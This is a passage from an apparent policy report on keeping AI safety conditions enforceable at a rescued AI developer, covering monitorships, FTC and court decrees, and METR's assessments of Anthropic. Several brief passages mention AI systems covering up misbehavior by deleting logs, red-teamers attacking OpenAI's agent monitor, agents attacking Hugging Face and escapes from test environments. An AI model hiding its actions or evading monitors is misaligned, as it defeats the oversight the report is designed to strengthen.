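In June 2018 the court allowed the DOJ to withhold its own analysis of the monitor's work and material about Siemens' business operations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent District Court Decision on Applicability of FOIA to Siemens FCPA Monitorship* (2018). But it ordered the release of some other information. The law firm Weil's *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information* (2018) observed that companies had until then presumed that what they gave a monitor would stay confidential. The ruling came five years after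 the request and long after Waigel had finished, which is too late for an outsider who wants to correct a weak monitor.

Even the names of possible monitors have been hard to obtain. Dylan Tokar, a journalist, sued the DOJ in December 2016 for records on how it selected monitors. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the DOJ withheld the names of unsuccessful candidates and of nominees' law firms. Outsiders therefore couldn't check those firms for business ties.

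Waigel's argument for confidentiality has some merit. An engineer who tells a monitor that a manager skipped a safety test is risking their career, and may say nothing if the conversation could appear in a newspaper. The company's lawyers will also worry that shareholders could use the engineer's statement in a lawsuit. These concerns justify keeping the engineer's name and the interview notes confidential, but they don't justify withholding the finding that someone skipped the test.

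Some monitors have also reported publicly. Volkswagen's monitor published annual audit reports while keeping his other reports confidential, and still learned enough to certify the company. Monitors of police departments under consent decrees routinely publish their findings. These examples don't show that employees were as candid as they would have been if all reports had been confidential, but the monitors were clearly able to do their work.

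### Which remedies are worth having

Since the government can also put pressure on a monitor, each remedy has to work against both sides.

| Remedy | Pressure from the company | Pressure from the government | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Strong protection | Strong, if someone else approves the list | May pick a weaker candidate |
| Payment from a fund | Strong | Strong, if the trustee is independent | Someone has to check the bills |
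| Rotation | Moderate | Moderate | Each new team has to learn the company's systems |
| Repeated tests | Strong for measurable terms | Strong, if a different body does the repeating | Duplicates some work |
| Ban on later work | Moderate | None, unless it covers government jobs | Fewer engineers will apply |
| Public summaries | Moderate | Moderate | May help an attacker |

**Repeated tests** deserve the highest priority because they can expose a false result whatever caused it. The engineering colleges in Gujarat worked well partly because the rules barred them from auditing those plants, so they had no business to win from them. A university or national laboratory could repeat an AI developer's tests in the same way if it took no money from the company. Repeating a fifth of the testing would add only about $1.7 million a year, plus staff costs, to the $8.6 million in computing costs estimated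 earlier.

**Random assignment** is riskier with one company than with 233 plants, where good and bad draws even out. In the Boeing example, which ranks 20 candidates from strictest to most lenient, a single random draw has a 25 percent chance of picking one of the five most lenient. If the government draws a panel of three, the chance that those five hold a majority is 14 percent. Whoever writes the list still has a lot of influence, so a court or a body with no stake in the loan should approve the list. Boeing's rejected plea deal would have let the company strike one candidate, and a drafter could keep that right as long as the company uses it before the draw.

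Paying the monitor from a fund protects its income, but the fee also has to be high enough to cover the work. If the trustee set the rate too low, the monitor would have the same incentive to skip measurements that Gujarat's auditors had.

The evidence that rotating monitors prevents capture is weak. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant, but false reports were still common because a lenient firm could always find work at another plant. If a new team needs six months to learn a developer's systems, replacing the team every two years would also use up a quarter of the monitoring time, and every five years a tenth. Changing the lead monitor every five years and a few specialists each year would preserve more of the team's knowledge.

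**Bans on later work** are common, and those in the Volkswagen and Boeing agreements ran for two or three years. They should also cover the monitor's firm and the company's main investors. But a monitor often gets the next appointment from the government, so a ban that covers only the company still leaves the monitor a reason to please officials. A ban that is too long would also discourage the engineers a monitor most needs. The fund could pay them part of their salary during the ban.

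Public summaries cost little to produce, and the agreement should require them from the start so that nobody has to sue for them. The monitor should write them, not the company or the government, and a retired judge could settle disputes over redactions. They should include figures that the company can't easily spin. Under the weight-security term drafted earlier, the monitor might report that it tried to copy the dummy file 80 times during the year, that three attempts succeeded, and that the security team reported five of the 80 late. The summary would name no employees, and the monitor could withhold details of each successful attempt until the company had fixed the weakness. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states apparently gives the public no such figures. The full report could still go to a second reader outside the agency that supervises the monitor, such as the Government Accountability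 Office, which could notice if the summary left out something important.

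## How orders are changed or ended early

Even an independent monitor needs an order to enforce. A twenty-year order spans five presidential elections, so someone in power will probably want to change it before it expires. A safety condition is most at risk when the government and the company both want to end it, because then neither will object.

### The FTC's test and the courts' test

Under section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can change its own orders when the facts or the law have changed enough to require it, or when the public interest does. The FTC described the procedure in a January 2025 decision about Meta. The agency serves an order to show cause that states the proposed changes and the reasons for them, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the answer raises substantial questions of fact, the FTC holds a hearing before the commissioners decide.

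"The public interest" is a very broad ground for changing an order. A company that objects to stricter terms can challenge them in a federal court of appeals, but if the FTC loosens an order, section 5(b) does not let the people it protected appeal.

A court decree is harder to change. Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge revise or end a judgment if applying it in the future is "no longer equitable". The Supreme Court explained what that means for consent decrees in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979, officials in Boston agreed to build a jail with a single cell for each person awaiting trial. The number of detainees then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The trial judge refused, applying a 1932 test that required a "grievous wrong".

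The Court found that test too strict and replaced it with a two-part test. A party that wants to revise an order must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that the proposed revision suits the new circumstances. It ordinarily can't rely on events it expected when it signed.

That last rule could do much to keep a safety condition in force after a rescue is repaid. Everyone who signs a rescue agreement expects the company to repay, so repayment alone should not justify ending a decree. A careful drafter would also list other foreseeable events, such as a change of owner or the arrival of much stronger models.

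A later case, *Horne v. Flores* (2009), gave companies and agencies a better argument for ending a decree. The Court held that a judge should stop enforcing a decree once the defendant has a "durable remedy" in place and no longer breaks the law. *Horne* concerned a state's schools, and the Court worried about old decrees binding newly elected officials. That concern applies less to companies, but judges have used the same language in company cases.

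| | FTC order | Court decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a change | The FTC's commissioners | A judge |
| The test | Changed facts or law, or the public interest | A significant change in facts or law, and a revision that suits it |
| If the agency wants stricter terms | It can impose them, and the company can appeal | It has to persuade the judge |
| If the agency and the company both want to end it | The FTC can end it | They have to persuade the judge |

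### Meta's lawsuits against the FTC

The hardest test of section 5(b) so far began on May 3, 2023, when the FTC proposed to tighten Meta's 2020 order. The proceedings could end with a ban on using minors' personal data to target ads or train AI, according to *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026). Meta went to court before the FTC decided.

In its first challenge, at the end of May 2023, Meta asked Judge Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the FTC. Meta argued that only a federal court could revise the settlement, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. Kelly refused that November. He reasoned that he had ordered Facebook to accept the new FTC order but had not ordered it to obey the terms, so he had no power over what the FTC did with them.

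Two days later Meta filed a separate suit claiming that the FTC's proceedings violated the Constitution, including its guarantees of due process and a jury trial. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss declined to halt the proceedings. He called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak", Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also refused to halt them, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed. The suit has been on hold since June 2025 at Meta's request.

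The FTC ruled on its own authority in January 2025. Meta had made four main arguments, and the FTC rejected all of them:

- **Consent orders are exempt.** Section 5(b) mentions orders issued after a hearing, and Meta never had one. The FTC answered that the section covers any order it issues under section 5, and that Meta had agreed to skip the hearing.
- **The 2020 order doesn't mention changes.** FTC rules require a settlement to state that the agency can modify the order, and Meta's 2020 papers did not repeat this. The FTC pointed out that Facebook's 2011 agreement did contain the statement and was still in effect.
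- **The FTC is really enforcing the order.** Only courts can do that. The FTC replied that it was changing future duties, not punishing past breaches.
- **A settlement is a contract, so one side can't rewrite it.** The FTC answered that it had issued an order to protect the public, and that Facebook had agreed in 2011 that the FTC could change it.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the chairman, agreed with the result but added in his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the agency had caused confusion by loosely calling its modification proceedings "enforcement". The commissioners did not decide whether Meta's conduct justified the changes. They also left open whether the 2020 order belonged to the FTC or to the court, because the D.C. Circuit was already considering that question.

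### The attachment to the court's order

The D.C. Circuit ruled for Meta on May 16, 2025, in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (Randolph, 2025). The court's reasoning depends on how the government put the 2020 settlement together.

The court's five-page order gave the court continuing power over that order's "construction, modification, and enforcement". Nearly all of the privacy duties were in a separate document, the new FTC order, which the government attached to the court's order as "Attachment A".

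Neither document explained whether the attachment was part of the court's order. If it was, the judge had a role in changing it, but if it was attached only for information, the FTC could change it like any other FTC order.

Attachment A was ambiguous. It carried the FTC's heading and docket number, but it began by stating that "this Court has jurisdiction". The D.C. Circuit concluded that the attachment was part of Kelly's order, based on what he had written when he approved the deal in 2020. He had praised the court's order for spelling out Facebook's obligations precisely, and almost all of those obligations were in the attachment. He had also warned that he might punish Facebook more harshly if it broke the attachment's terms.

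The ruling gave Kelly's court power over both documents. It also overturned his 2023 view that he could not enforce the privacy duties, so a breach could now presumably bring contempt as well as civil penalties. The judges did not decide whether the FTC may change the terms on its own and sent that question back to Kelly.

The court paused the case from August to December 2025, and the two sides filed new briefs between February and May 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The Trump administration has continued to defend the FTC's power, arguing in an April brief that Meta settled "against a statutory backdrop that allows the Commission to modify its own administrative order", as quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports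 that Meta's lawyer argued at a November hearing that the court has exclusive power over the settlement. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The proposed changes have waited three years and seven months, or about 18 percent of the order's twenty-year term. Users who were 15 in May 2023, when the FTC sought to protect their data, are now adults. If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to start again before the judge, under the stricter test from *Rufo*. If Meta loses, the FTC still has to settle the facts, and Meta can then appeal or revive its constitutional suit.

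The courts caused only part of this delay. Apart from a short pause in March 2024, they repeatedly refused to stop the FTC. Meta's answer, normally due in 30 days, took eleven months because the agency granted several extensions. The FTC then took another nine months to decide the question of its own authority.

One sentence in the 2020 papers could have prevented the dispute by stating whether the FTC, the court or both could change Attachment A. Anybody drafting AI safety terms also has to choose who can change them. Putting the terms in a court order makes it slower to update an outdated test, but it also makes it harder for an agency to abandon the test.

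X's 2023 lawsuit had the same two-document structure. Like Meta, X preferred whichever authority seemed more likely to leave it alone. X wanted the judge to loosen its FTC order, while Meta wanted the judge in its case to stop the FTC from tightening one.

### Governments that stop wanting enforcement

Between 2025 and late October 2026, the federal government dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that often opposes the administration. The total includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements that companies had already signed (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). Some of the investigations might never have led to charges, and every new administration drops some of its predecessor's cases. The reversed settlements are the best evidence on whether a long order can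 survive a change of government.

**Monitorships.** In 2025 the DOJ ended two monitorships early at Glencore, a mining and commodity-trading company that had pleaded guilty to bribery and price manipulation in 2022. In memos that May, the DOJ told prosecutors to review existing monitorships and settlements to see which they could end. Its reasons were that monitors can cost more than they achieve, and that some companies had reduced their risks and improved their compliance programs. Those reasons are sensible, but the DOJ judges for itself whether they apply, and the public rarely sees the monitor's reports.

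**FTC orders.** In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and the order barred it from offering a service that generated reviews. The order would normally have lasted twenty years, but it lasted about one. The FTC found that its original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Ferguson had voted against the case when it was first brought.

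The FTC had a fair point about Rytr, because a tool that can write fake reviews can also write honest ones. The wider policy is more worrying for a safety condition meant to last after a rescue is repaid. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of all FTC orders, and for changing or ending those that unduly burden AI innovation. An order requiring a safety test that delays a model's release would be an obvious candidate for change or termination.

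In July 2025 the FTC also set aside two orders from oil mergers, which had kept one executive off Chevron's board and another off Exxon's. It reasoned that the complaints had not alleged an antitrust violation. The FTC did not need a judge's approval for these decisions or for the one in Rytr.

**Pardons.** In March 2025 President Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, which owned the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. That January, a judge had fined the company $100 million and put it on two years' probation for failing to maintain controls against money laundering. When Trump later pardoned the founder of Binance, a larger exchange, the White House blamed the founder's prosecution on the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". That explanation doesn't fit BitMEX well, because prosecutors first charged its founders in 2020, during Trump's first term.

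A pardon ends probation, so a monitor whose authority came only from probation would lose that authority immediately. The president does not have to give a reason, and no court can review the decision on its merits. But a pardon covers only federal crimes, so it would not cancel an FTC order, a contract or a state's decree.

A pardon would not stop a judge from imposing fines to make a company obey a civil decree. The Supreme Court explained in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925) that the pardon power does not cover that kind of contempt, only criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff whom a judge had found guilty of defying a court order.

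### The president's control of the FTC

For 90 years the FTC's design offered some protection against sudden reversals. The agency has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the FTC Act, the president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds. One was Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who had dissented from the 2019 Facebook settlement. Her lawsuit, *Trump v. Slaughter*, led to the June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that gave the president more control over the agency.

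The administration argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to someone voters can remove. This is a serious argument. An unaccountable agency may also make mistakes, and a future president who cares about AI safety could use control over the agency to enforce an order more strictly.

How the FTC treats a company under a twenty-year order, though, now depends more on each election. Of the five commissioners who issued the January 2025 decision on Meta, only Ferguson remained by mid-2026. This matters more because the public-interest test in section 5(b) is broad, and the commissioners who apply it may have little freedom to disagree with the White House.

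### The judge who kept TikTok's decree

The best evidence for court approval comes from TikTok. In 2019 the FTC accused TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, of collecting young children's personal information without their parents' consent. Musical.ly paid $5.7 million and accepted a court decree. According to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026), the decree required the company to follow the children's privacy law, remove videos made by users under 13, and either delete improperly collected data or get parents' consent. Some of the decree's reporting and record-keeping duties run through 2029.

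The DOJ sued TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, in 2024 for breaking the same law. In August 2026 the companies agreed to settle for $400 million. They would pay $300 million at once and the other $100 million only if the court ended the 2019 decree. That $100 million was more than 17 times the original penalty. Constantin points out that the payment can mean either that the government negotiated extra money or that freedom from oversight was worth $100 million to TikTok. Both are probably true, and together they explain why neither side had a reason to defend the decree.

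The DOJ argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management, compliance staff and privacy practices. ByteDance did make one large change in January 2026, when it agreed to set up a majority American-owned joint venture for TikTok's US business. The venture told the court that it asks all users for their date of birth and has systems to detect children who lie about their age.

In a tentative ruling on September 18, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail he could not determine that the changes were a "durable remedy", or that ending the decree was "suitably tailored to the asserted change in circumstance" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). These reasons closely follow the tests from *Horne* and *Rufo*. Wu also found that neither side had shown that events had made the decree's duties unnecessary.

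Wu held a hearing three days later and refused to approve the settlement, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). Law360's *'So What?'* reports that he would not end the decree just because the DOJ asked, and that he complained the department had given him no information about why he should.

Wu objected to the lack of evidence, so a better-documented request might still succeed. An independent monitor's report could have supplied that evidence, such as how many children under 13 still had accounts. A judge can keep a decree in force but can't make the DOJ look for violations.

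Another judge had reached a similar result in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders, had settled a discrimination case against Townstone, a small Chicago mortgage company, in late 2024. Under new leadership, the bureau joined Townstone in asking the court to cancel the settlement and return the $105,000 penalty. The judge refused, citing the importance of final judgments. But the bureau did not need a court's permission to end orders it had issued itself, and it ended several, including one against Navy Federal Credit Union over overdraft fees.

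### Which protections would help

| Event | Protection it supports | What that protection can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Wu keeps TikTok's decree | Court approval before an early end | Make the government enforce the decree |
| The FTC sets aside Rytr's order | Court approval | Save an order that rests on a weak complaint |
| Trump pardons BitMEX's owner | A civil instrument or a state enforcer | Restore probation or a criminal fine |
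| States win money and new rules from Meta while the FTC's changes wait | Several enforcers | Force the FTC to act on its own order |
| Boeing's victims fail to stop the dismissal of its charge | Rights for third parties, written into the settlement | Help people whom the settlement doesn't name |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* | A statute that limits what the agency may give up | Stop Congress from repealing the statute |

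**Court approval** has the strongest support, because it worked in the TikTok and Townstone cases even though both parties wanted to be released. It works only after a judge has entered the decree. In May 2025 the DOJ withdrew from a proposed decree for the Minneapolis police before the judge had approved it, and he dismissed the case. A rescue agreement should therefore delay payment to the company until the court has signed the decree.

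Minneapolis stayed under oversight when the federal decree failed because it had more than one enforcer. Minnesota's human rights department already had its own court-enforced settlement with the city, and monitoring under it continued. The states have also achieved far more than the FTC against Meta since 2023, with their August 2026 settlement and New Mexico's $25 billion judgment. But these states sued under their own laws and could not have enforced the FTC's order. To enforce a rescued developer's safety terms directly, a state would have to sign the decree as a party.

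Third parties need written rights for the same reason. The Supreme Court said in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that people outside a consent decree can't enforce it, even if the parties meant it to benefit them. The detainees in *Rufo* could oppose the sheriff because they had brought the original case. Who should have that role at an AI developer is less obvious, because a stolen model could endanger almost anyone. The simplest answer may be to let the monitor speak to the judge before an order ends early, and to require public notice so that others can object.

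A statute could go further by forbidding an agency to shorten a safety order without a court's approval, and by letting states enforce it. The children's privacy law in the TikTok case already lets states sue. The power to dismiss officials does not let a president rewrite a statute, though officials can still choose not to enforce one.

A simple calculation shows how much it helps to require more than one consent. Suppose that in each four-year presidential term there is a 30 percent chance that the responsible agency wants to end the order. Suppose also that a judge would agree to one request in four, and that a state with a veto would want to end the order in 30 percent of terms. If the chance that everyone agrees in a given term is *p*, the chance that the order ends early at some point in five terms is:

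1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

| Who has to agree | Chance per term | Chance of an early end within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | 30% | 83% |
| The agency and a state | 9% | 38% |
| The agency and a judge | 7.5% | 32% |
| The agency, a state and a judge | 2.25% | 11% |

The percentages are invented, and real decisions are not fully independent of one another. A judge may be more willing to end a decree if a state agrees, and a company that lobbies the federal government can lobby the state too. The benefit of each extra consent is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But an agency acting alone would protect the order poorly even if it had only a 10 percent chance of wanting to end it in each term, because the order would still have a 41 percent chance of ending early.

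## What a monitor at an AI developer would have to check

A judge can keep an order in force for twenty years, but the monitor still needs promises that an outsider can check. Some of an AI developer's promises are much easier to check than others, so it helps to sort them by the evidence that would show whether the company kept them.

| Kind of condition | Example | Evidence | Access the monitor needs | Skill |
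|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act that leaves a record | The company ran a safety test before releasing a model | Test logs and release dates | Original records, not copies the company selects | Auditing and some software engineering |
| State open to inspection | Only 40 people can reach the model weights | Permission lists, and attempts to get in without permission | Live systems, without notice | Computer security |
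| Measurement that depends on method | A model scores below 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge | The model's answers and a record of how the testers ran it | The model itself, and enough computing to repeat the test | AI evaluation, plus a specialist such as a biologist |
| Judgment | The remaining risk is acceptable | The company's argument and the data behind it | Internal research, forecasts and the people who decided | Broad experience of AI risk |

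**Acts** are the easiest to check, because the monitor can compare the date of the test with the date of the release. It is harder to show that the company tested the same model it released, since developers may adjust a model until the last few days. The monitor can check this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file at all. If the hash in the test log matches the hash of the released weights, the company tested the model it released.

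Logs can also go missing. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents, and at an AI developer the AI systems themselves might do something similar. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehavior. In a summary in its *Updates*, METR urges developers to treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security. A monitor would be safer receiving a copy of each log as the system writes it than asking for the logs months later.

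The state of a developer's systems can change overnight. A permission list from June 30 doesn't show who could reach the model weights on June 12, so the monitor needs the history of changes as well as surprise visits. The list also shows only who is supposed to have access, so someone has to try to break in. In 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live system, but METR had not verified this, according to a list of related news in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A monitor would have to repeat the attacks to check such fixes.

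**Measurements** of the same model can differ widely. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. Testers who allow one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 percent, while those who allow ten and count any success will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, so an agreement that sets a limit of 50 percent must also state the number of attempts. It must also state which tools the model may use and whether testers may first train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, as someone who stole the weights could.

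A monitor cannot verify **judgments**. It can examine whether the company's reasons support its conclusion, but no test will show that a risk is "acceptable". In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample (METR, 2026). That is a much weaker finding than that the risk was high. Two competent reviewers might have disagreed about it, so an agreement that includes a judgment should name the person who makes it.

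### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest published outside review of an AI developer so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned measurements and judgments. It set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic and its critics both worry about such a speedup, which would leave everyone else less time to check each model.

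METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also learned when each model became available to most of the company's employees, a date outsiders normally never see. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

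Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and showed scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A safety condition that applied "if progress exceeds twice the historical rate" would therefore lead to a dispute over statistical methods.

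METR also found a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private report could tell how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

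Readers of METR's own report have a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

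Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the problem worse. It is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a judge or an agency could still read it in confidence. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and a monitor should have the same right. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

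Anthropic also withdrew part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Computing use leaves detailed records, so this was probably among the easiest questions to answer. METR could disclose the withdrawal but could not insist on the check, whereas a monitor acting under a court order could ask the judge to enforce it.

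### Access that a company can withdraw

Other reviews in 2026 gave outsiders less to work with. For a review of another part of Anthropic's August report, METR's staff saw only the company's internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, but METR's report on it, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers a single month.

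Access then improved quickly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

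All of this is voluntary. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A condition that survived repayment would solve that problem, because the company could no longer choose whether to let the outsider in. Developers now give desks and internal tools to outsiders they admit voluntarily, so a rescued company would find it hard to argue that a monitor needs less.

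### Proposals and laws on outside audits

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors do a review limited in time and scope, and at the highest they check continuously and design their work to withstand deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A monitor with a twenty-year term could start at one level and move to a higher one as methods improve.

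State laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to hire any. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and does not require an outside audit either. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

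European Union law goes further. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice also committed to using outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on how to assess whether developers could lose control of their systems.

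None of these laws requires a company to have a permanent outside monitor. California's act could still help a rescue negotiator in the United States, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a failing developer had made such a statement, the state would have the real dispute that a consent decree needs, and that dispute would be much more closely related to safety testing than an ordinary consumer complaint is.

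### The DOJ's guidance on AI compliance programs

The federal government has taken a lighter approach. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors nine pages of guidance on judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies have used that name for AI since a September executive order, and the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The Department of Justice (2026) issued the guidance along with a new task force that coordinates its criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

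For a monitor, the most useful part of the DOJ's instructions to prosecutors concerns records. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors will consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do, what warnings they had and what the system did. Suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation starts. Prosecutors will also ask whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", under which a model's provider does not store what users typed or what the model answered.

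These questions come close to defining an act that leaves a record. A drafter could turn them into duties, but Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance itself creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing or recordkeeping method. The guidance applies when prosecutors are already looking at a possible crime, and a developer that skips a promised safety test may not have committed one.

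The guidance also still treats having a compliance program as separate from obeying the law. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a program that devotes proper attention to AI even if it fails to prevent misconduct. That standard is fair for deciding whether to punish a company that tried, but it would be a poor one for a release condition, because there the government needs to know whether the test took place.

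### How often a monitor should report

Facebook's assessor reported every two years. In a report of November 20, 2026, METR found that the length of task AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures this length by the time a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes half the time. If the trend continues for *t* months, the length grows by a factor of:

2^(*t* / 3.6)

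| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times |

In late 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that would take a person up to about 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would raise that to 2,700 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. A monitor who reported in December 2026 and then not again until December 2028 would be describing two very different technologies.

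The trend may slow, and most of METR's tasks involve software. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as dangerous. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, task lengths would still grow tenfold in two years.

The time it takes to write a report matters too. Volkswagen's monitor had 150 days from the start of his first review to deliver his findings. At METR's rate, task lengths would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, so parts of the report could be out of date when it was delivered. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its access ended, which shows that a small team can work much faster. But its review of the August risk report came out almost four months after the mid-July date of the models it discussed, which is about the time task lengths take to double.

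The alternative to fixed dates is to start a review when a specified event occurs. Suppose a developer gives a new model to its staff in March and releases it to the public in August. A report due each December would arrive nine months after staff began using the model. A review triggered by the public release would start five months after staff began using it, while one triggered by internal use would start in March. Internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. A review triggered by the start of a large training run would begin even earlier and give the monitor time to prepare tests.

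The company usually decides whether a trigger has occurred. It could describe a new training run as an update to an old model, or record an escape from a test environment as a software fault. Defining a large run by the compute it uses would remove some of that discretion but could miss important progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a trigger based on compute alone would have given little sign of it.

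Reviews on fixed dates can catch events the company fails to report. They can also catch slow changes that wouldn't trigger a review, such as a gradual increase in the number of people with access to the model weights. A sensible schedule would require a short report after each training run, first internal use, release or incident, and a broader one every three months. The monitor would need continuous access to the logs to report that often.

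### Who could staff the monitor

Few organizations have done this kind of work. METR, the obvious candidate, lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, fewer than the 30 specialists in the earlier cost estimate. Money is not its main constraint, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

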